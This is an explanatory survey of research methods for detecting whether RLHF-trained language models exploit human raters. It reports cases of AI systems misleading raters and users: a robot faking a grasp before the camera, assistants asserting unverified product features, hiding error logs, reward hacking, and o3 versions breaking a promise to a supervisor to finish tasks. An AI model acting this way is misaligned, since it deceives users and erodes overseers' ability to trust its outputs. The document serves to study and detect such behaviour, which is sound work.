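# Experimental designs for measuring exploitation of human feedback

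## How raters train a model and how a model can fool them

Language models are programs that produce text, and developers train them partly on human opinion. People called raters judge a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the sort of output they judged well. Raters can only approve what looks good to them, which leaves room for rater exploitation, a change produced by training that wins approval through raters' weaknesses rather than through better work. The term does not imply that the model intends this. Training that rewards approval favours whatever brings approval, which may include confident wording, invented evidence, or errors in places where raters seldom look. Studies of rater exploitation try to find out whether training has changed a given model in this way or whether the model simply makes mistakes.

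### Preference training

Preference training teaches a model to produce outputs that raters, or a model of raters, score highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but there are no such rules for scoring how helpful an answer is, so developers derive the reward from human judgments.

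OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), joint work with DeepMind, is an early demonstration. A simulated robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one closer to a backflip. The software looked for the reward function that best explained these choices, trained the robot on that function, and collected more comparisons where its estimate was least certain. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

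The same cycle works for text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

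From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the network until differences between its numbers predict the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

If two outputs have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them. If one output scores a point higher, 73% of raters should prefer it, and if it scores two points higher, 88% should. The formula doesn't include correctness, so correctness affects the score only to the extent that it affected raters' choices.

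In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. No rater reads these answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to output y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable.

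Two variants of this method also push towards what raters preferred. Direct preference optimisation, which the statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers from it and returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

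The method often works as developers intend. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). A study of exploitation therefore has to allow for cases where approval and accuracy rise together.

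### Correctness, ratings and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. Correctness is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The rating is what an individual rater records, typically in a few minutes. The reward is the reward model's score, a cheap automatic substitute for the rating. Training directly optimizes only the reward, so correctness and ratings improve only as far as they correlate with it.

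Ratings diverge from correctness when raters lack the time, knowledge or care to check. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or in agreement with the user. Raters may also understand the task differently from the researchers. In a summarisation project that preceded the work of Stiennon and colleagues, raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by constantly checking agreement. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which suggests that even careful people often disagree about a two-sentence summary.

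The reward is an imperfect copy of the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of new raters 69.6% of the time, while raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. An average like this can hide errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Random errors in the reward tend to average out over many answers, but a consistent bonus for length can push the model toward longer answers during training.

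Recent reward models still have biases of this kind. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it opened with an admission of uncertainty. The researchers then took questions on which a reward model already scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases at best and 63% at worst.

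How a leaning among raters ends up in a language model is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Under light optimisation, and with β as the penalty weight from above, their result comes to

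change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

Sycophancy therefore grows if agreement scores higher on average, but it hardly changes if the starting model almost never agrees. The derivation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so its prediction was also tested on public reward models. These models scored agreement higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts that contained a false belief. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

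A flawed reward does not always do damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward that equals true quality plus a constant, which scores every output wrongly but still ranks them all correctly. The familiar pattern in which reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls is one of several possible outcomes. Finding a biased reward model is therefore a reason to check the outputs for exploitation, but it does not show that exploitation has occurred.

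### Fooling the reward model and fooling people

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of excessive optimisation. As they relaxed the penalty for drift, raters at first liked the summaries better, then worse, and eventually the reward was inversely related to the raters' preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a string of question marks and a plea for help. Posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent produced nearly the same phrases. The reward model gave such text high scores, although any reader would reject it.

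After training on an automatic reward, the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) became 43 percentage points less accurate on 320 test questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon, grew by an average of 86 words, and scored higher on an automatic measure of how much they resembled a lawyer's work. The result shows that the model exploited a reward, but leaves open whether a human reader would have believed the answers.

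The classic case of a model fooling raters comes from another task in the 2017 robot project, in which a robot had to grasp an object while raters watched through a single camera. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, classifies this as exploitation of human perception. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

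Wen and colleagues argue that fooling people is both harder and more harmful than fooling only the reward model. It is harder because the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, without human ratings of its new answers, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people. It is more harmful because people can reject bad output only if they recognise it. A developer who reads a few samples will notice garbled summaries, but may be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer, as a rater may be. Catching such an answer takes a standard that does not depend on how convincing it is.

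### The basic rates

A reference label is the verdict that a study treats as correct. It may come from an answer key, a suite of software tests or a panel of experts, and many papers call it the gold label. Once every output has a reference label and a rater's verdict, a study can calculate the approval rate, which is the share of outputs that raters judge correct or good. It can also calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct.

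In a hypothetical example, developers ask a model the same 100 questions before and after preference training, and raters mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 12 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 66% | 78% |
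| False positive rate | 30% | 60% |

Correctness has not changed, and all 12 extra approvals went to wrong answers, but someone who saw only the approval rate would report a better model. The false positive rate, which is the share of the 40 wrong answers that raters approved, has doubled. The share of approved answers that are wrong is a different figure, which rises from 18% to 31%.

Rising approval with flat correctness does not by itself show exploitation. Suppose that after training the raters had approved all 60 correct answers and still only 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Approval would have risen to 72% with the false positive rate unchanged at 30%, probably because clearer writing helped raters recognise correct answers, which would be harmless. Wen and colleagues reported the pattern in the table with real raters and two real tasks.

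These comparisons need blinding, which means raters don't know which model or condition produced an output. A rater who knows an answer comes from the newer model may trust it more for that reason alone, and the approval rate would then measure the model's reputation.

### Rival explanations

Exploitation would produce the numbers in the table, but so could at least five other things.

Ratings can rise because a model's style improves. Preference training tends to improve layout, tone and completeness, and raters asked whether an answer is good can legitimately count these. Researchers most often suspect length. Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote longer summaries after training, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred them to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. To control for style, researchers can ask raters to judge only correctness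 and can compare answers of similar length and format.

The trained model may also have faced easier questions. If the two models received different batches, an easier batch can raise the trained model's approval and hide a fall in its correctness. Using the same questions for both models removes most of this problem. However, a model that improves will get the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on hard questions, where raters miss more mistakes. The false positive rate then rises even though no answer has become more deceptive. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues computed the rate only on questions that both models got wrong.

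Raters may also have been careless. If they judged the trained model's answers last, late in a long shift, they may have approved them without checking. Mixing the two models' answers in random order spreads the effect of fatigue evenly between the two models. Experimenters can also plant known errors to see whether raters are checking at all.

The reference labels can also be wrong. Suppose that 12 of the trained model's 40 "wrong" answers were in fact right and that raters approved all 12. True correctness after training would be 72, and raters would have approved 12 of the 28 answers that really were wrong. Labeling errors would account for most of the apparent deception, and the model would have improved.

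The last is a faulty training run. A programming mistake can withhold information that a model needs to answer correctly, so that it can earn reward only by sounding right. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise this objection to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who dispute it. Raters in such a study may really have been fooled, but the finding would still be weak evidence about preference training that developers carry out properly.

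Each design described below is meant to rule out some of these explanations, but none rules out all of them. A test with planted errors involves no training run, so faults in training can't distort its results, but it also can't show that training changed anything. A comparison before and after training can show a change, but any fault in the training run can distort it. Neither design shows whether the model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one, which requires separate measures of what the model believes.

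## Telling exploitation from honest error

Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has an OLED screen when it does not. The customer cannot tell from this statement whether the assistant misread the product data, had the right information and stated the opposite, or had no information and gave the answer that customers tend to like.

A wrong output is an honest error if it reflects the model's own mistaken information and if raters' failure to notice the error didn't lead training to favour it. Both conditions are hard to observe, since the first concerns what happens inside the model and the second its training history. Researchers therefore use definitions they can measure. Some compare approval with correctness, some compare a model's claims with its beliefs, and some change the model's beliefs about its grader to see whether its behaviour changes. The same model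 can count as exploiting its raters under one definition but not another.

### Approval and correctness

Under the simplest definition, which uses only outcomes, a model exploits its raters if training raises approval by more than it raises correctness, or if raters approve a larger share of its wrong answers after training than before. Wen and colleagues used both criteria and also reported the raters' overall error rate. This approach needs reference labels and blinded verdicts for the model before and after training, but no access to the model's internals.

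Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account for raters who see only part of what a model did. Let G be the true value of a piece of work, and G_obs the value that a rater would estimate from the visible part. The rater can then err in two directions:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A model shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference model if its average E⁺ and average G_obs are both higher. In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, which keeps a failed installation out of the log. A rater who finds no message about the second program has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

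The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a model leads raters to underestimate it less but does the work less well. An assistant might print a long log that nobody wants to prove that an installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that a model with the best possible ratings but less than the best performance must show at least one of the two faults, compared with a best-performing model that gets lower ratings. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters.

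Real studies have no best possible model to compare with, but they can use the model from before training. In the earlier table of 100 answers, a right answer can be counted as worth 1, a wrong answer as worth 0, and approval as an estimate of 1. Average overestimation then doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 while the average rating rises from 0.66 to 0.78, so the trained model shows deceptive inflation. However, the definition is easy to meet because it doesn't require the extra overestimation to have caused the extra approval. If clearer writing had won approval for six more right answers and one more wrong answer had been approved by chance, the model would still meet it. A study should therefore also report how many of the additional approvals went to wrong answers.

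### Sensitivity and criterion

A higher false positive rate can mean that errors have become harder to spot or that raters have become more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements in psychology, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each answer seems correct to the rater to some degree, and that right answers seem more correct on average. The rater approves an answer if it seems correct enough to pass a threshold.

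Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the rater leans towards approval. If H is the share of right answers that raters approve and F is the false positive rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

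c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

The following figures are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that raters approve | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 41% | 65% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Criterion c | −0.15 | −0.71 |

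These raters tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, and most of the change is that they approve answers more readily. The false positive rate would have reached 63% if only the criterion had moved, and 43% if only sensitivity had. Someone who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude instead that the model had learned to hide its errors. That conclusion would have been correct if approval of right answers had stayed at 70% while approval of wrong answers rose to 65%, because sensitivity would have dropped to 0.14. The false positive rate is 65% in either case, so a study has to collect verdicts on right answers as well as wrong ones.

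A shift in the criterion doesn't rule out exploitation. If raters judged the two models in separate sessions, they may have been more lenient in the second. But if the same blinded raters saw both models' answers in random order, they could have been more lenient toward one model only because of something in its answers. A confident tone that makes right and wrong answers alike look better would appear in these formulas as a lower criterion, yet it would still win approval without improving the answers. However, raters who are swayed by tone need different help from raters who cannot find the errors.

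The formulas also assume that raters' impressions vary as much for right answers as for wrong ones. A study can check this if raters state how confident they are instead of only approving or rejecting answers. Wen and colleagues' raters did this on a five-step scale.

### Claims and beliefs

Outcomes alone can't show whether a model that makes a false claim is mistaken or has the facts right and states something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes this as the difference between truthfulness and honesty. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A paranoid man who reports a bribe that never took place is honest if he believes it happened, but he is not truthful. Under a belief-based definition, a model exploits its raters if training moves its claims away from what it internally rates as true.

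Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure of this gap. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to truth. For each statement in a set they record the model's belief p, which is the probability it assigns to the statement being true, and its claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

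BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

r(p, y) = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable is yes or no. An index of 0 means claims follow beliefs perfectly, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of r.

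Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 in 50 statements and 0.1 in another 50. If it asserts the first group and denies the rest, the index is 0. If training leads it to assert 40 of the unlikely statements too, then μ₁ is 0.54, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If the model asserted all 100, the index would be undefined because there would be no denied statements to average, even though this is the worst case.

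#### The Marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues applied the index in a simulated shop called Marketplace. A customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has the table of features. The customer names one feature as a requirement and asks which products have it. The researchers varied the assistant's data on the cheapest product, which showed the required feature as present, absent or unspecified. They made 1,200 scenarios of each type.

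In one scenario, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button, and the data did not show whether the cheapest model had one. Before training, the assistant said this was unclear. After training, it said all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

A second language model classified what the assistant had claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta:

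| Assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before → after | Expresses uncertainty, before → after | Claims it is absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. These figures describe the model's claims, not raters' mistakes. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than becoming confused about it.

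The trained model still claimed the feature more often when it was present (97.8%) than when it was absent (67.9%). In a signal detection analysis that treats these claims as yes-or-no verdicts, sensitivity fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the criterion moved from about 0 to −1.2. This suggests that the model's claims tracked the data somewhat less closely, but that the larger change was a general shift towards saying yes.

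The models behind these figures came from an earlier study by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customers and the raters in that study, so no human rater took part in the training. The table is good evidence that training for approval can make a model's claims diverge from facts in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on real people's approval, and it provides no evidence about whether people would believe the claims.

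#### Whether token probabilities measure belief

To estimate the model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it whether the product had the feature and told it to answer with a single digit for yes or no. They then took the probability of the first token (the first word or piece of a word in the reply). They acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture the model's uncertainty.

The option with the highest first-token probability can differ from the one a model chooses in its written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two for six models on multiple-choice questions. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions in a knowledge test and on as many as 66.2% of questions about public opinion. Some mismatches arose because the model refused to answer, and mismatches remained when the prompt told models to start with a letter. When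 the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the most probable first token for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to prompt changes and cautions against relying on first tokens alone. However, both papers test whether the first token predicts the written answer, and a written answer may itself differ from what the model believes.

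The belief question also allowed only yes or no, while the question used to classify claims had an option for uncertainty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an uncertain agent can interpret a question about its beliefs as asking what it holds to be the case, how probable it considers each answer, or what its best guess is. A model that assigns a 55% probability to a feature being present could honestly say "yes" if asked for a guess and "I don't know" if asked what is the case. This ambiguity makes any single value of the index hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain the rise in the index, because the wording was the same before and after training.

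The choice of test cases can also distort the index. In a second set of scenarios, Liang and colleagues included only products with a known flaw, and asked whether the model believed the flaw existed and whether it disclosed it. An ideal assistant would answer yes to both every time, so there would be no variation to correlate and the index would be undefined. High values in such a sample, like the 0.952 they found for GPT-4o-mini and the 0.987 for GPT-4o, are therefore weak evidence of almost total indifference to truth unless the study also includes products without the flaw.

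*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to validate a measure of belief. The researchers ask a model for a probability and then, in a separate conversation with the same information, ask it to choose an action. If the stated probability captures the belief behind the action, also knowing the action should not improve predictions of the truth. If it does, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses and compares it with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference, but for weak models it was a much worse summary. Researchers studying a current frontier model could therefore trust a direct question more than those studying Llama-3-8b could, provided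 they ask for a number and do not rely on first-token probabilities.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs and observe how its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs. Graders usually reward what users and developers want, so a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its users. To tell them apart, the test puts what the grader rewards in conflict with what users and developers want.

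The researchers first generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same tasks. If R is the rate at which a copy shows some feature f, the result is

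gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues first convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only one party's preference may assume that others share it. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the results hardly depended on which party it was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns what its grader likes may infer that users like it too.

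To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the test could tell them apart. It could on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the test failed to recover a known answer in some validation cases.

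They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its coding job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the preferences were reversed. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On questions of coding style, the gap also grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed comparatively little when it was not. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

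The grader in these documents was automatic, so the results do not show that o3 exploited human raters. Researchers could adapt the design by teaching one copy that raters reward confidence while users want open admissions of doubt, and teaching the other copy the reverse. A positive result would be informative, but a null result would be ambiguous because the model might not have absorbed the new belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the evaluators want.

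### Propensity and effect

A model may use manipulative language often without changing anyone's mind, or rarely but to great effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore measure propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) separately from efficacy (how much people's beliefs and behaviour change). The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to argue for one side, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

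In the policy conversations, an automatic judge checked responses for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed or strengthened their views, or in their willingness to sign a petition or donate money. In finance and health, explicit instructions to manipulate were more effective on some measures of belief.

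Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

The Marketplace data support the same separation. After training, vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" became more common, as did literally true but misleading statements. The association with worse purchases disappeared for the qualifiers but nearly doubled for the misleading statements. The labels are also unreliable. When Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether assistants' responses contained various kinds of misleading language, agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

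Efficacy is also ambiguous, because good arguments change people's minds too, and Akbulut and colleagues' measure includes those changes. Reference labels reduce this problem in studies of raters, because approving a wrong answer is a mistake whatever persuaded the rater.

### Intent

The word "intended" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to the researchers' intentions or the model's. Wen and colleagues use it for the researchers' intentions. They call sophistry intended when an experiment induces misleading behaviour on purpose, for instance by prompting a model to deceive, training it on bad examples or using a reward designed to be exploited. Sophistry is unintended when it arises from prompts, data and rewards that nobody designed to produce it.

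Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on the errors that Wen and colleagues' own models made after RLHF. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

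It is less clear which experiments count as unintended. For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their raters tended to rely on a few simple tests. This could be seen as a fair imitation of human judgement or as a reward with a known loophole. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's objection raises a similar question, since training a model without the information it needs is not ordinary training, even if nobody meant to withhold it.

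Researchers also disagree about whether the model itself must intend anything. Lang and colleagues require no intent, only that a model raises its ratings while raters overestimate the model more, and they contrast this with work that includes intention in the definition of deception. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately subverting a person's reasoning, but they measure the use of manipulative tactics and the change in people. Liang and colleagues take a middle position. They attribute to a model an "effective intent", which they infer from the outcomes it prioritises, and reject the view that only the designers' intentions matter.

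The robot that placed its gripper in front of the camera could exploit its raters without intending to or even having a concept of a rater, because raters approved the trick and training reinforced it. Knowing whether a model represents its raters still helps predict its behaviour. A model with a fixed habit of sounding confident will probably keep it when the raters change, while one that tracks what its raters reward may behave well under expert raters and return to misleading answers under less careful ones. Only the test with changed beliefs directly checks whether a model represents its raters, and a model that does not respond to it may still have an exploitative habit.

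### What each definition supports

A study should claim no more than its measurements allow.

| Definition | What the study must measure | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Approval grows more than correctness | Reference labels and blinded verdicts, before and after training | Training improved ratings more than it improved the work |
| The false positive rate rises | Verdicts on questions that both versions get wrong | Raters approve wrong answers more often than before |
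| Sensitivity falls | Verdicts on right and wrong answers | Raters have become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones |
| Deceptive inflation | True value and perceived value on the same scale | Ratings and overestimation both rose |
| Claims part from beliefs | The model's claims and a validated measure of its beliefs | The model's claims follow its beliefs less closely than before |
| Behaviour follows beliefs about the grader | Behaviour of two copies with opposite beliefs | The model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards |
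| Propensity | How often outputs contain misleading tactics | The model uses such tactics at a certain rate |
| Efficacy | People's beliefs or choices, with a control group | Contact with the model changes what people believe or do |

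## Choosing a task with checkable answers

Most of these measurements need a reference label for every output, so the choice of task limits what a study can find. The task's answers should be hard for raters to check in the time they have, so that the model can mislead them. Researchers still need to be able to check the answers themselves to count how often this happens.

The model must also get enough questions wrong. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions per task. If each version of their model had answered 90% correctly, they could have measured the false positive rate on at most 25 questions, those that both versions got wrong. Tasks can become too easy within months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers can choose harder questions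 or a weaker model, though results from a weak model may not apply to a strong one.

Finally, the model needs room to argue its case. A bare "B" on a multiple-choice question gives a rater little to be persuaded by.

### Reading long passages

*QuALITY* (2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read. Three to five people answered each question without a time limit, and their majority vote became the answer key. They also said whether the question had a single best answer, and they earned a 50-cent bonus when both responses matched the majority. Agreement was fairly high, with a median of 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

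Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it, and raters, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which was correct. This format produces many wrong outputs, since a model that guesses is wrong half the time. It also gives the model a wrong option that is plausible enough to argue for, because some careful readers had already chosen it. However, if the answer key is wrong about a question, the most popular rejected option is probably the right answer.

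QuALITY's answer key contains mistakes. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, took 202 questions from QuALITY and corrected or deleted those with annotation errors. It also found that a reader could answer most of the questions by extracting paragraphs from the text. A rater with a search function may therefore catch errors that a rater without one would miss.

The answer key covers only the chosen option, not the argument for it. An output with the right option counts as correct even if it supports that choice with an invented quotation. If a rater notices the invention and rejects the answer, the study records the rejection as the rater's mistake.

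### Programming with hidden tests

APPS is a set of programming puzzles, each with a description, a sample solution and an average of 34 tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes all its puzzle's tests. Wen and colleagues gave raters ten minutes per program and let them run it on their own inputs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. A program that works only on small inputs could therefore satisfy the raters but fail the hidden tests, which makes the task well suited to detecting exploitation.

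The model has less room to argue here than in QuALITY because the raters saw only the program, but it can still influence them through how it writes the code. The tests that serve as the answer key don't measure readability, although raters struggle to find a bug in code they can't follow. The tests also miss any error on an input they don't cover.

### Expert questions and formal proofs

Some questions are hard for almost anyone to check. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Expert mathematicians supply its answer key, but they make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. An answer key that holds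 only final answers also misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

The questions can also be too hard for the raters. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones even before training, their sensitivity is already near zero and can't fall much further. Any change in their verdicts will then be a change in how readily they approve answers. A study of sensitivity therefore needs raters who catch some errors and miss others.

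Mathematical proofs can be checked by computer using Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used Lean to grade attempts at 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A study of raters would need easier problems to get a usable mix of right and wrong outputs. The model could write an ordinary argument for the raters and a Lean proof for the answer key.

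Lean checks the formal version of a problem, which may differ from what mathematicians meant. Epoch AI had an AI write the formal statements for 18 of the 68 problems, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that errors may exist. The model's ordinary-language argument may also have a gap that the Lean proof fills, or it may be sound even though the model failed to write it in Lean. A missing Lean proof is therefore not enough to label an argument wrong, and someone has to find the error or prove the opposite claim.

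### Purchases with a known outcome

In the Marketplace shop, the researchers write the product table, so they know whether a purchase meets the customer's requirement and can tell the customer afterwards. Liang and colleagues did this with human participants in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They had trained two copies of Llama-3-8b on the verdicts of simulated customers, who gave their verdicts straight after the conversation for one copy and after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision for the other.

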